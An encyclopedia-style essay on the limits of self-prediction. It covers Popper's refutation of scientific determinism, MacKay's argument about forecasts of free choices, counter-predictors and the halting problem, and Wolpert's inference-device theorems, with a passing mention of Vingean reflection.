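# Limits on self-prediction in Popper, MacKay and Wolpert, and their bearing on Vingean reflection

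## Popper's argument that a predictor cannot fully predict itself

Self-prediction is a predictor's forecast of its own future state or output. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have studied its limits since the mid-twentieth century, mostly for what they might show about determinism and free will. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no predicting machine inside the physical world can fully predict itself, even if the laws of nature are deterministic. In 1960 the brain scientist Donald MacKay presented an argument about forecasts of a person's choices, and the physicist David Wolpert later proved a general theorem about devices that draw conclusions about the universe containing them. The same limits bear on Vingean reflection, the problem in alignment theory of how an agent can reason about another agent, often its own successor, whose exact actions it cannot predict.

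### Laplace's demon

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing at a single instant, and could analyse all these data. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. Later writers named this intelligence Laplace's demon.

This picture combines two ideas. The first is that the present state of the world and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Patrick Suppes, in *The transcendental character of determinism*, expresses this by calling a phenomenon deterministic if its equations have exactly one solution for the given initial and boundary conditions. The second idea is that somebody could work out that future beforehand, which Suppes's definition does not require. A computer in a sealed box may run a fixed program, each state following strictly from the last, whether or not anyone can know what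 it will display next.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish between external and embedded predictors. An external predictor stands outside the universe, knows its initial state and laws, and calculates the rest. An embedded predictor is a physical part of the universe it predicts. They assume that determinism implies predictability for the external predictor, but argue that it does not do so for any embedded predictor.

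Popper's arguments also draw on mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, proved in 1931, shows that any consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine could list, has sentences that it can neither prove nor refute. His second theorem shows that no such system can prove its own consistency. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. People can often settle single cases, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide the question for every program and every input.

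### The target: scientific determinism

Popper first presented these ideas in a November 1948 talk and published them in 1950 as a two-part paper, "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics". That year he also defended them at Princeton, with Einstein and Bohr in the audience. Physicists commonly held that quantum theory had brought indeterminism into physics and that the older theories of Newton and Maxwell implied determinism. Popper disputed the second claim. He called the older theories "prima facie deterministic" to leave open whether the world they describe is deterministic.

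Popper's target was a thesis he named scientific determinism, which holds that a predictor inside the world can calculate any event in advance, to any desired precision. His argument depends mostly on the predictor being inside the world. He included this condition because, as Baczyński (1999) explains in *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera*, he saw Laplace's demon as a super-scientist and not as a god. Laplace had turned determinism from a truth of religion into a truth of science, so the demon may surpass human scientists only where their powers have no definite limit. Jaeger (2015), in *L'Univers irrésolu*, reports that Popper therefore concluded that the demon cannot measure initial conditions with absolute precision and has to predict the physical world as a part of that world.

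Popper also replaced the demon because nobody could test a claim about an intelligence with unlimited information on a possibly infinite universe. His substitute was a machine that measures quantities in a finite region and makes forecasts to a chosen, finite precision. In his 1950 wording, scientific determinism holds that for every prediction task of this kind, someone could build a predictor that completes it. *The Open Universe*, written in the 1950s and published in 1982, adds a "principle of accountability", which requires a determinist to be able to calculate in advance how precise the initial measurements need to be. Without that rule, anyone could excuse a failed forecast by saying the measurements were too imprecise.

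Popper otherwise assumed a very capable predictor. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, quotes the list from page 71 of *The Open Universe*: the predictor knows all the universal laws of physics, can carry out all the relevant mathematics and logic, is a physical thing, and is part of the system it is to predict. Popper's argument needs both of the last two conditions, which are restrictions more than abilities.

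### The arguments of 1950

The paper contains arguments about self-description and self-information, and one that draws on Gödel. The argument from self-description runs roughly as follows.

1. To calculate a system's future state, a predictor needs a description of its present state.
2. If the system includes the predictor, the description must cover the predictor's own memory.
3. Writing the description into that memory changes the memory.
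4. The description must then cover the change, and writing that down changes the memory again.

So the description never becomes complete. Popper gave the example of a person drawing a plan of the room he is sitting in, who can never show the stroke he is making at that moment. The usual literary example is Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who spends a year writing about the first day of his life and is then further behind than when he began.

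For machines that run programs, Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 removes the regress. It states that for every computable way of transforming programs, some program computes the same function as its transformed version. A programmer can therefore include the step "obtain the complete text of this program" in any program, and some finite program carries it out. The method uses one piece of text twice, as in this instruction: *Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Whoever obeys it writes out the entire instruction, including the quotation, without needing an endless series of smaller copies inside it.

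A program that has its own text and input can work out its starting state and calculate its later states from it. It does not need to revise a record after each stroke, as the man with the plan does. Two recent papers use self-description to prove limits on prediction, so prediction fails in their proofs even though the self-reference succeeds. *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (2026) applies Kleene's theorem to show that there is no effective predictor family in the paper's technical sense. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) uses the theorem to construct an experiment that contains a given predictor and falsifies its forecast.

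Popper's worry still partly holds at the level of atoms. A physical memory can hold far less information than is needed to specify an arbitrary microscopic state of the matter it is made of, so a machine cannot store the position of every one of its own particles to arbitrary precision. Rummens and Cuypers class this as an epistemic limit, one of finite capacity, and set it aside by granting their predictor as much capacity as it needs. That seems fair for their purpose, but it is a little harsh on Popper, whose predictor was supposed to be a real machine.

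A closely related argument is that a machine changes its state whenever it stores information about that state. The stored information then describes the machine as it was a moment ago, so a forecast based on it starts from outdated data. But a deterministic machine can calculate this change and allow for it. Similarly, a clerk can add a last line to a ledger of 100 lines that reads "this ledger has 101 lines", and adding the line makes it true. The change caused by storing information therefore isn't enough to show that a machine cannot fully predict itself. Showing that requires a case in which no entry the machine could store would be true.

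Popper's point about information also applies to predicting other things. According to Takács, Popper argued that once a system acquires information about its predictor, its behaviour depends on the predictor's behaviour. The two then form a single system, and the predictor can forecast the other only by forecasting itself. A limit on self-knowledge could therefore also limit the predictor's knowledge of its surroundings. MacKay studied the special case of a person who hears a forecast of his own choice.

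Popper also argued from Gödel's theorem. He supposed that the machine would later hold a certain body of information and would then be asked whether that information is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the machine cannot settle the question from that information. Popper inferred that it also cannot settle beforehand whether it will be able to answer. Printing an answer is a physical event, so there would be a physical event that the machine cannot predict.

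Rummens and Cuypers reply that a predictor of physical events need not address mathematical questions about its own consistency. An engineer could build one that returns an error message to all such questions, and that response would be perfectly predictable. The reply looks right, since Popper granted the predictor only the mathematics relevant to its forecasts. Moreover, a machine's behavior can be predictable even when the question it is working on is undecidable. If a consistent machine searches for a proof of its own consistency, it will search forever, and an observer with good reason to trust the machine can predict this in advance.

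Takács, by contrast, holds that Popper's case depends on whether Gödel's theorems apply to physical predictors. If that were so, the case would be weak. Rummens and Cuypers find the 1950 arguments interesting but not fully convincing, and add that Popper seems to admit this near the end of the paper. Popper's later version, however, doesn't rely on any theorem of arithmetic.

### The later version and the limit of time

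In his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper summarizes the new proof as showing that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He meant prediction by deduction from laws and initial conditions, which a machine can do by calculation. As Jaeger notes, a person who has made up his mind can say what he is going to do, barring outside obstacles, and Popper did not dispute this.

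Popper gives the proof in section 22 of *The Open Universe*, "The Impossibility of Self-Prediction". According to Jaeger's summary, he idealises the predictor as far as he can. It works deterministically, has to predict only deterministic systems, and always reaches an answer if the task is explicit enough. His one essential assumption is that its operations take time, which excludes machines that have every answer at once. Popper concludes that a predictor predicting itself can complete its answer only after the event or, at best, at the same moment.

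Popper argues for this using a set of structurally identical predictors, though two are enough to explain the argument. Both start in the same state, and each must forecast the answer the other will reach. Because the machines are deterministic and identical, they run in step and finish at the same instant, so neither forecast comes before the event it predicts. A single machine that tries to forecast its own answer has the same problem, because it behaves exactly as its twin does.

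In this argument, the event the machine cannot predict has to be its arrival at the result. If it finishes a calculation at eleven and prints the result at noon, then in between it has a correct prediction of what it will print. But it could not have had the result before the calculation produced it.

The delay builds up when a machine simulates itself step by step. Suppose the machine performs 1,000 steps a second and needs ten steps to simulate one. At 12:00 it starts computing the state it will be in at 12:01, after 60,000 steps. The simulation takes 600,000 steps, or ten minutes, so the answer arrives at 12:10, nine minutes late. At 12:01 the simulation has only reached step 6,000, the machine's state at six seconds past twelve. The simulated machine is also simulating itself, and has reached step 600.

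Better engineering can reduce the delay but cannot make the prediction arrive before the event. If the machine took one step for each simulated step and needed no time to set up, the answer would arrive at exactly 12:01, which is Popper's "at best". Suppose instead that it needed only half a step for each simulated step. After 1,000 steps, its memory would contain its complete state at step 2,000. That state would contain the complete state at step 4,000, which would contain the one at step 8,000, and so on. Each record would have to be smaller than the memory containing it, and a finite memory cannot hold an endless series of such records.

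Popper's result does not rule out shortcuts in prediction. A machine that only counts can write down now what its counter will show in an hour, and much ordinary self-knowledge is similarly coarse but correct. Popper's argument requires that some predictions have no shortcut, and later work supports this. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* supposes that a universal computer could act as a predictor and deliver every result sooner than the computation it predicts. But for any given output, some program is the fastest that produces it, and a predictor that delivered the output sooner would amount to a faster program, which is a contradiction. So every universal predictor is too slow for some tasks, including predicting its own most time-efficient actions. Wolpert proved a more general result in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, that no computer can reliably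 predict the future faster than it occurs, however early it starts.

### From "not predictable from within" to "indeterministic"

Section 23 of *The Open Universe*, "The Refutation of 'Scientific' Determinism", extends the result to the predictor's surroundings. A predictor that cannot forecast its own results cannot forecast what it will do because of them, and so cannot forecast its effects on its surroundings. In Baczyński's account of the reasoning, its forecasts can then be only as accurate as is possible when its own influence is ignored. Scientific determinism holds that events can be predicted to any chosen degree of precision, so on this argument it is false.

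Popper thought that human knowledge showed the same limit on self-prediction in daily life. A scientist who cannot predict today what he will learn tomorrow cannot predict how he will act on it. Popper opened a section on the subject with a joke by Henri Poincaré, who declined to make predictions because, if he had known tomorrow's discoveries, he would have published them long ago to secure priority.

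How much the refutation proves depends on how determinism is defined. Popper's 1950 definition requires only that for each prediction task there could be some predictor. If a machine cannot predict itself, a second, faster machine might still predict it, and a third might predict the second. Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that self-reference and the amount of computation required cannot stop Alice from predicting Bob, provided she keeps her forecast from him until it has come true. She could seal it in an envelope for him to open afterwards.

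*The Open Universe* rules out this way around the argument by defining scientific determinism as requiring that one can predict the state of any closed physical system from within that system. Alice and her envelope then belong to the system along with Bob, so she has to predict herself as well. Popper held that his proof also covers whole societies of interacting predictors. The members might predict one another, but the society as a whole would not have its future results in advance.

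A world may be completely determined and still be unpredictable to everyone who lives in it. The philosopher W. B. Gallie raised an objection of this kind to Popper. After an event, we can see that a sufficiently full description of the earlier state, together with the laws, logically implied it. The implication holds even though nobody could finish the calculation in time.

Popper accepted this. In Jaeger's account, he writes that he is not trying to refute determinism as such, which he considers irrefutable, and he allows that a very simple mechanical world, determined throughout, seems logically possible. He answers that scientific determinism was always a claim about predictability. Determinists had concluded from the success of scientific forecasting that forecasts could improve without limit, and he says he has refuted that conclusion. He used the term "metaphysical determinism" for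 the view that the future is fixed whether or not anyone can know it. He rejected that view too, but on other grounds, which he had put to Einstein in conversation: it would make the future superfluous, like a film whose first frame settles all the rest, and the passage of time an illusion.

Takács nonetheless interprets Popper as treating the impossibility of self-prediction as evidence that the universe as a whole is indeterministic. Popper's terminology makes this reading easy, because he called the denial of scientific determinism "indeterminism". Used this way, the word covers both a world with several possible futures and a world with a single future that nobody inside it can calculate. We cannot tell from his argument which of these worlds we live in.

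Other critics doubt that determinists need scientific determinism as Popper defined it. Anthony O'Hear, as reported by Baczyński, argues that the proof concerns one peculiar sort of forecast, knowledge about one's own knowledge. A determinist could exempt such forecasts and keep the rest of the thesis. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) similarly suggests that a definition of prediction that requires an embedded predictor suits questions about the physical world as a whole better than questions about a particular process.

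Jaeger, by contrast, thinks Popper has destroyed any support determinists could draw from science, because science is always done by people inside the world. Popper's proof does not show that much. The forecasts that made determinism attractive were of eclipses, tides and planetary orbits, which astronomers affect far too little to matter. The failure of self-prediction does not undermine those forecasts, so their success is still decent though inconclusive evidence that the laws governing such systems are deterministic.

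## MacKay's logical indeterminacy of a free choice

Popper's predictor has difficulty because it must forecast itself. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who turned to brain research in the early 1950s, considered one person forecasting another. The forecaster can know as much as Laplace's demon and stays right as long as he keeps the forecast to himself. The difficulty starts when the other person reads it. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay credited the basic logical point to Popper's 1950 paper, but he used it to defend free will and left open whether determinism is true.

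### A brain that inspects itself

In the late 1940s a few scientists interested in how the brain works formed the Ratio Club, which met at the National Hospital in London and included Alan Turing. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, quotes MacKay recalling that he put a paradox to the club in about 1952. MacKay had imagined an instrument, the cerebroscope, that would let a person look at any part of his own brain.

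If the person points the device at his own visual system, seeing the picture changes the system it shows. Coghill (2023), in *Behind the eye*, compares this to the howl of a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker. A written report would avoid this problem. But MacKay saw no similar solution for the part of the brain that stores a person's beliefs, because believing any report on that part changes it.

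### The argument of 1960

MacKay turned the paradox into an argument about free will in his 1960 paper in *Mind*, "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice". Norman's *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay* (2004) sets out what MacKay called the stock argument against free will. If physical causes determine everything in my brain, and my decisions follow from what happens there, then an observer with full information could know my choice before I make it. My feeling of freedom would then be an illusion due to my ignorance of the true state of affairs.

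Many defenders of free will reply that quantum events leave gaps in the chain of causes. MacKay thought this a bad defence because a choice with no connection to the brain state before it would look irrational, and random events in the brain would make a person less responsible for what he does. So he accepted the premises of the stock argument and rejected the inference, in roughly these steps.

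1. Suppose that a person's brain is fully mechanical, so that its state and the influences on it settle what it does next.
2. Suppose also that the brain embodies everything she believes, so that none of her beliefs can change without a physical change.
3. A hidden observer records the state of her brain and correctly works out what she will choose.
4. She sees the forecast and comes to believe it.
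5. Her brain now embodies a belief that it did not contain when the observer recorded it. The state on which the forecast rested no longer holds.

MacKay concluded that the observer's forecast is valid for the observer but that the chooser would be wrong to believe it. For her it is "logically indeterminate". In MacKay's popular version of the argument, the observer could correctly forecast whether you will choose porridge or prunes for breakfast, provided he kept the forecast from you.

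Step 5 is not enough for MacKay's argument. The forecast has lost its evidence, but it may still be true, since the person may choose porridge anyway. To explain what is wrong with believing a forecast that might come true, MacKay relied on the idea of an unconditional claim to assent.

### Unconditional assent

MacKay (1970), in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, defined unconditional assent as assent to which one is logically committed by accepting the theory and data behind a claim. For example, anyone who accepts celestial mechanics and the astronomers' measurements has to accept the predicted date of an eclipse, because the eclipse will happen on that date whatever they believe. In a later exchange, which Coghill reports, MacKay split the idea into two conditions. A claim demands my unconditional assent only if I would be correct if I believed it and incorrect if I disbelieved it.

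In *Man as a Mechanism*, a talk from the same period as the *Mind* paper, MacKay (1960) used three parts of the brain to show where a description of a person loses this claim. A description of the part that manages metabolism causes no difficulty, because believing the description doesn't affect that part. Breathing is harder, because the excitement of reading about it may change its rate. But a scientist who knows he will show you the description can calculate that effect and give a rate that will be correct once you have read it.

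The last case is the blank part of the brain that will receive the description itself. If the scientist describes it as blank, the description becomes false when you take it in. If he describes it as it will be afterwards, the description is false until you take it in, so you make no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay thought a choice was like this case, because a person who is still deciding has not yet formed the belief about what she will do.

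### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

MacKay also gave a quicker argument, that an observer who tries to allow for the effect of his forecast must then allow for the effect of that allowance, and so on without end. But an endless series of corrections does not rule out a correct forecast to announce, and MacKay's own breathing example shows that there can be one.

Let *a* be a forecast and F(*a*) what happens once people believe it. If people believe the forecast, it comes true only if F(*a*) = *a*, meaning that *a* is a fixed point of F.

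Suppose that a pollster correctly calculates that a candidate will win 60% of the vote if nobody publishes a forecast. The voters like to help whoever is behind, so if they believe a forecast of *p*, the candidate's share will be

F(*p*) = 0.70 − 0.40*p*.

If the pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 0.70 − 0.40 × 0.60, or 46%. If he corrects the forecast to 46%, the result is 51.6%, and a further correction to 51.6% leads to about 49.4%. Each error is two-fifths the size of the one before, so the corrections approach 50%. He could also find the forecast that matches the result directly, by solving *p* = 0.70 − 0.40*p*, which gives 50%.

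A fixed point can exist even when repeated correction never reaches it. If F(*p*) = 1 − *p*, a forecast of 50% would come true. But a forecast of 60% produces 40%, and a forecast of 40% produces 60%, so a pollster who starts with either one and keeps correcting will alternate between them forever.

Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that forecasts of this kind exist whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a similar proof the same year. When the forecast is a single percentage, the result cannot be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so if the reaction has no jumps, the result must equal the forecast at some forecast from 0% to 100%.

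A choice between two dishes involves a jump, so the theorem does not cover it. Novotný (2022), in *John D. Barrow o problému svobodné vůle*, translates a chapter in which the cosmologist John Barrow describes a stubborn diner who chooses salad when told he will choose soup, and soup when told he will choose salad. An observer who announces either dish to him will be wrong, although announcing odds instead may restore a fixed point.

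In the discussion after MacKay's talk, a Major Hume suggested a way to predict what such people will choose. The observer could work out that a contrary man who hears "porridge" will choose prunes, tell him "porridge", and privately write down "prunes". MacKay accepted that this could work, but pointed out that the observer could not claim the man ought to believe what he was told. The private forecast would fail if the observer told him about it.

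Hume also asked whether a computer program could reproduce the same situation. MacKay said that it could reproduce the logical aspects, but that a computer handles only tokens of beliefs, so nothing is true or false for it. That view concerns who can have beliefs, but the physical part of the argument applies to any system that stores a forecast and changes its behavior as a result.

Most diners would not defy a prediction of what they will order. Coghill says that he would never have beans with a hotel breakfast, so an observer could tell him this in advance and he would believe it and act as predicted. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, states the general objection that in a deterministic world, hearing a forecast is one more physical influence, which a forecaster with enough computing power could include in the calculation. Fink calls this a fallible intuition. The theorems of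 1954 show that it holds where reactions are continuous, but it fails for Barrow's diner.

MacKay therefore cannot base his argument on the endless series of corrections, but he can still base it on whether the voters would be wrong to disbelieve the forecast. If they believe the published figure of 50%, it is correct. If they all dismiss it, they vote as they would have without it, and the candidate gets 60%. They would be right to believe the forecast but not wrong to disbelieve it, so it has no unconditional claim to their assent.

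### Whether truth depends on who is asking

MacKay held that a true statement is one that anybody would be right to believe. The hidden observer's forecast does not meet this standard, so he called it not true but only "valid" for detached observers. He named this dependence on standpoint "logical relativity", by analogy with Einstein.

The philosopher C. J. F. Williams objected within months. Suppose Jones wrongly thinks it is Tuesday. He cannot believe the statement "Jones is mistaken in thinking that it is Tuesday" without giving up the mistake. Yet the statement is true for everybody, including Jones, so a statement about a person can be true even if that person cannot rightly believe it. MacKay answered that Jones can later admit he was wrong, whereas a person who declined to believe a forecast of her choice has no mistake to admit. He expanded on this answer in his 1967 Eddington lecture,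 *Freedom of Action in a Mechanistic Universe*.

Norman also describes Williams's second point, that the obstacle is causal, not logical. The observer's data included the fact that the chooser had not heard the forecast, and telling her changes that fact. If a reliable astrologer made the same forecast from the stars, she could believe it without changing the data it was based on. After the event she can say, "If I had not heard, I would certainly have chosen porridge." Williams held that this is the observer's statement in the past tense.

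In 1971 J. W. N. Watkins tried to keep MacKay's conclusion without his relativity by writing the conditions into the forecast, as in "The candidate will win 60% if nobody publishes a forecast." The voters and the pollster can both believe this, and publishing a forecast doesn't make it false. MacKay objected that such statements obscure a real difference between the detached observer and the chooser. The observer has a forecast with no conditions left to settle, which the chooser can't get however many conditions are added.

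According to Coghill, MacKay wrote in the same reply that the chooser has no reason to deny that distant observers may hold a correct forecast of both his choice and his beliefs, and that he would be deluding himself if he thought he could falsify their secret expectations. MacKay did not regard this as a concession, and referred readers to his 1960 paper for the same point. But in the popular essay he had said that you have the power to falsify the forecast and the observer only denies you the opportunity. The two statements are consistent only if the power is one you would have if somebody told you the forecast, since you will act as it predicts while it stays secret.

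Williams and Watkins seem to be right about truth. Whether a forecast is correct may depend on whether the chooser hears it, and we can say so without making truth relative to persons. People do differ in which forecasts they can use.

### A forecast that includes its own acceptance

William Hasker took the criticism further in 1978 by proposing that the observer start with a forecast that ignores its own effect, calculate what would happen if the subject heard it, revise the forecast, and repeat until the changes become negligible. This is the pollster's series of corrections, and it can fail in the same ways. Norman suggests that MacKay would have replied that nerve cells fire partly at random, so tiny differences could matter. But MacKay could not have used that reply here, because his argument assumes a deterministic brain.

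Hasker's final forecast also covers the subject's reaction to it, stating that he will believe it and then act as it describes. If the calculation is right, disbelief is causally impossible. MacKay answered that the question was one of logic. A subject who disbelieved the forecast would make it false, so he would not be wrong to disbelieve it, and it still has no unconditional claim to his assent.

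Coghill, who is otherwise sympathetic, thinks this answer fails by MacKay's own standard. MacKay had called a decision free only if there is no full description of its outcome beforehand that the person, on learning of it, would rightly regard as inevitable and could not falsify. A subject who cannot disbelieve Hasker's forecast cannot falsify it, even though he would have falsified it if he had disbelieved it. The objection looks sound, and MacKay could escape it only by dropping the requirement that the person be able to falsify the forecast.

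Coghill also accuses MacKay of confusing two kinds of necessity. In a deterministic world, it is necessary that if the brain is in a certain state, a certain action follows. The action itself need not be necessary, because the brain might have been in another state. Coghill tries to repair the argument by comparing a possible world in which the subject hears the forecast with one in which he does not. In the world where he hears it, the original brain state does not occur, so nothing follows from it, and Coghill concludes that the subject's future is open there. But the brain is in some other state in that world, and if determinism is true, that state also leads to just one action. The repair therefore shows only that the data about the original state no longer imply what the subject will do.

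### Blindspots and freedom

Sorensen (1982), in *Moore's Problem and the Prediction Paradox*, offers a simpler way to describe what MacKay noticed. He uses "blindspot" to mean a consistent proposition that certain people cannot know at certain times. The model is a sentence that puzzled the philosopher G. E. Moore, "It is raining but I do not believe it." This can be true of me, and you can know that it is, but I cannot. Williams's statement about Jones works in the same way.

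One of Sorensen's examples is a person's decision just before she makes it. Some philosophers had argued that decisions have no causes, because if they did, they would be predictable in principle, and a person could then know her decision before making it, which is impossible. Sorensen rejects this argument because other people may be able to know what she is about to decide even though she cannot, just as they can know that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it.

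If we treat MacKay's forecasts as blindspots, they are true or false, and only the ability to know them varies from person to person. On Sorensen's account, there is then a fact that the chooser doesn't know and that her position prevents her from knowing. MacKay would have disliked this consequence. He insisted that she is not ignorant of anything, since no evidence exists that she could use. Fink accepts that she is ignorant and makes this ignorance the basis of free will. People deliberate only while they do not know what they will decide, and Fink thinks this ignorance produces the feeling that several options are open.

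On either account, MacKay found a weakness in the stock argument. Its last step treats the observer's forecast as a truth that the chooser ought to believe instead of her own view that the matter is undecided. She has no such duty when her choice depends on what she believes about it. MacKay held that she would be right to believe that she has a decision to make, that it will not be made unless she makes it, and that she will be responsible for it. At least the first two beliefs can be true in a deterministic world, and she makes no mistake by thinking the matter over.

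It is much less clear that this indeterminacy amounts to freedom. Hasker argued that MacKay's condition is too easy to meet. A complete forecast of someone's mind has to state whether the person believes it, so it cannot be correct both if he does and if he does not. No complete forecast could therefore have an unconditional claim on anyone who has beliefs, so even people who act under hypnosis or compulsion would meet the condition.

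Forecasts that cover only actions avoid this problem, but whether they have an unconditional claim to the agent's assent does not separate free acts from unfree ones. A man who detests beans will freely refuse them whether or not he believes a forecast that he will, so the forecast has an unconditional claim to his assent, as the forecast of an eclipse does. A shy man may blush because he believes a forecast that he is about to, when he would not have blushed if he had dismissed it. That forecast has no unconditional claim to his assent, even though blushing is not a free choice.

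MacKay could exclude the blush, because he also required that the outcome be up to the person. But then the main difference between free and unfree acts is whether the outcome is up to the person, and philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism can adopt that criterion without any argument about forecasts. Those who think the two are incompatible will say that an outcome settled before the person was born was never up to him, and MacKay's argument gives them no reason to change their minds.

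## Counter-predictors, the halting problem and Wolpert's inference devices

Barrow's stubborn diner chooses the opposite of whatever he is told he will choose. A simple circuit can also do the opposite of what is predicted. Takács describes one, adapted from the philosopher Richard Holton. A box has a red lamp and a blue lamp, one of which will light at noon. At 11:59 a predictor must forecast which by pressing a red or a blue button. A sensor detects which button it pressed and lights the other lamp. The predictor will be wrong whichever button it presses, even if it knows every law of nature, the state of the universe and the wiring of the box, and has unlimited computing power.

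The box is a counter-predictor, a system that learns what has been predicted of it and does the opposite. In 1965, Michael Scriven discussed people with a motive to behave this way, and thought they revealed an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a machine can do the same, so this kind of unpredictability isn't enough for freedom. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) also argues against using such cases to show that free will is compatible with determinism. Philosophers still disagree about why the prediction fails.

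### Why the prediction fails

According to Rummens and Cuypers, the failure needs three conditions at once: the predictor is part of the universe, its forecast reaches the subject, and the subject is contrary. They explain it by counting equations. Let P be the colour of the button and A the colour of the lamp. In a deterministic universe the initial state U₀ settles both:

P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀).

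A correct forecast also requires P = A. That makes three equations for two unknowns, so there may be no solution, and there is none when the circuit makes A = not-P. A predictor outside the universe makes a forecast P* that is not an event in that universe. Requiring P* = A adds a third unknown along with the third equation, and a solution always exists.

The embedded predictor may have all the information it needs and still be unable to report the right answer. Suppose its designer makes it press red whenever it can find no consistent answer. At 11:58 it can work out that it will press red and that the blue lamp will light. But it cannot report this with the buttons, because pressing blue would light the red lamp.

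In Scriven's version, the subject calculates what the predictor will forecast, without having to see the forecast, and then does the opposite. Rummens and Cuypers accept this as a variant of their second condition, since the subject could have obtained the necessary data only through earlier direct or indirect contact with the predictor.

Victor Gijsbers argued in 2023 that neither this contact nor the predictor's place inside the universe matters. Takács reports that he explained the failure using Turing's proof on the halting problem. That proof is a diagonal argument, which takes a given method and constructs a case that contradicts any answer the method gives about it. Applied to the lamps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

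1. Suppose that a program H reads the text of any program that controls the lamps, and always outputs the colour that program will light.
2. Write a program D that obtains its own text, runs H on it, and lights the other colour.
3. If H outputs red for D, then D lights blue. If H outputs blue, D lights red.
4. So H is wrong about D.

D computes the forecast itself, so nobody has to reveal it. A demon outside the universe who used H to forecast D would get the same wrong answer.

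Stefan Rummens replied in 2024. According to Takács, he dismissed the comparison with Turing's proof as a formal construction with no bearing on physical agents. He also insisted that a prediction is a physical event, in which a predictor calculates a result and stores it in a memory or a brain.

The two sides seem to mean different things by an external predictor. Rummens and Cuypers's predictor is right by definition, so a machine that did the opposite of its forecast would have to satisfy A = not-A and so cannot exist. Gijsbers's predictor runs an algorithm that machines inside the universe can run too. If both are right, an infallible external predictor must have something that no counter-predictor inside the universe can get. This could be a method that no machine can carry out, or it could be data, since the calculation starts from the complete state of the universe, which a small circuit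 cannot store. Rummens's dismissal still goes too far, because D is only a short addition to H and anyone who could build H could build D.

Takács sides with Gijsbers and, following Popper, argues that the problem stems from self-prediction, because a predictor whose forecast affects its subject has to forecast its own act. Takács imagines that Peter's computer reads his brain, calculates his next decision and shows it to him. As with MacKay's chooser, the forecast may fail once Peter has read it, but it may also be a fixed point and come true. Takács rules out this second possibility by adding that Peter can always contradict the forecast, but that makes Peter a counter-predictor.

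The predictor that presses red by default is a further difficulty for this view, because it forecasts its own act correctly and still fails. Similarly, H could not output the right colour for D even if its programmer told it in advance which colour it would output. In each case the predictor's output has to match the opposite of that output, which is impossible however much the predictor knows about itself.

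### Wolpert's definitions

David Wolpert based a general theorem on this impossibility. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) starts from the set U of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. Each member *u* is one history across all time. Any quantity, such as tomorrow's weather, is a function Γ with a value Γ(*u*) in each history. Wolpert considers only functions with at least two possible values.

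An inference device is a pair of functions (X, Y) on the same set of histories. The setup function X gives how the device is set up, including its data, its program and the question it must answer. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer must occur in at least one history. Wolpert uses this model for observation, prediction and memory, because in all three somebody prepares a system and then gets an answer from it about the world.

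For a quantity with many values, Wolpert divides the task into yes-or-no questions. The probe f_γ equals +1 if the quantity has the value γ and −1 if it has any other value. A device weakly infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup *x* such that

Y(*u*) = f_γ(Γ(*u*)) in every history *u* where X(*u*) = *x*.

In other words, for each question of the form "Is it γ?", some way of setting up the device guarantees a right answer.

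Suppose there are only four possible histories. A forecasting machine has one lamp, which shows green for yes and red for no. Somebody has wired up a second lamp that always shows the opposite colour.

| History | Setup (X) | Machine's lamp (Y) | Weather | Opposite lamp (−Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Will it rain?" | green | rain | red |
| 2 | "Will it rain?" | red | dry | green |
| 3 | "Will it stay dry?" | green | dry | red |
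| 4 | "Will it stay dry?" | red | rain | green |

The machine infers the weather, because each setup gives the right answer to its question in both of the histories where it occurs. It cannot infer the colour of the opposite lamp. Under either setup it correctly answers whether that lamp is red, but to answer whether that lamp is green, its own lamp would have to be green exactly when the opposite lamp is, and the two lamps are never the same colour.

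To prove the general case, let Γ be −Y for any device. The right answer to "Is Γ equal to +1?" is then −Y, so a suitable setup would have to guarantee that Y = −Y. No such setup exists, because neither +1 nor −1 equals its own negative. This proves part (ii) of Wolpert's Proposition 1, which states that for every device there is a yes-or-no function it does not infer. No device infers its own conclusion either, because the question "Is Y equal to −1?" also requires Y = −Y.

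Wolpert gives a version for a computer in a deterministic universe. The laws of physics carry all the states of the universe in which the computer's display reads "yes" today forward to a set of states next week. The computer is asked whether next week's state will lie outside that set, and today's display gives its answer. The state will lie outside the set exactly when the display reads "no", so either answer is wrong. This holds however long the computer has to work on the question, and even if its programmer has typed in the correct answer.

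### Devices that infer each other

Another device may well infer the function that defeats the first one. But Wolpert's Theorem 1 shows that no two "setup distinguishable" devices can weakly infer each other. Two devices are setup distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

To see why, suppose Alice's and Bob's devices infer each other. Then Alice has a setup that guarantees her answer equals Bob's, and Bob has one that guarantees his answer is the opposite of Alice's. If they can choose their setups independently, some history contains both setups. In that history, their answers would have to be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

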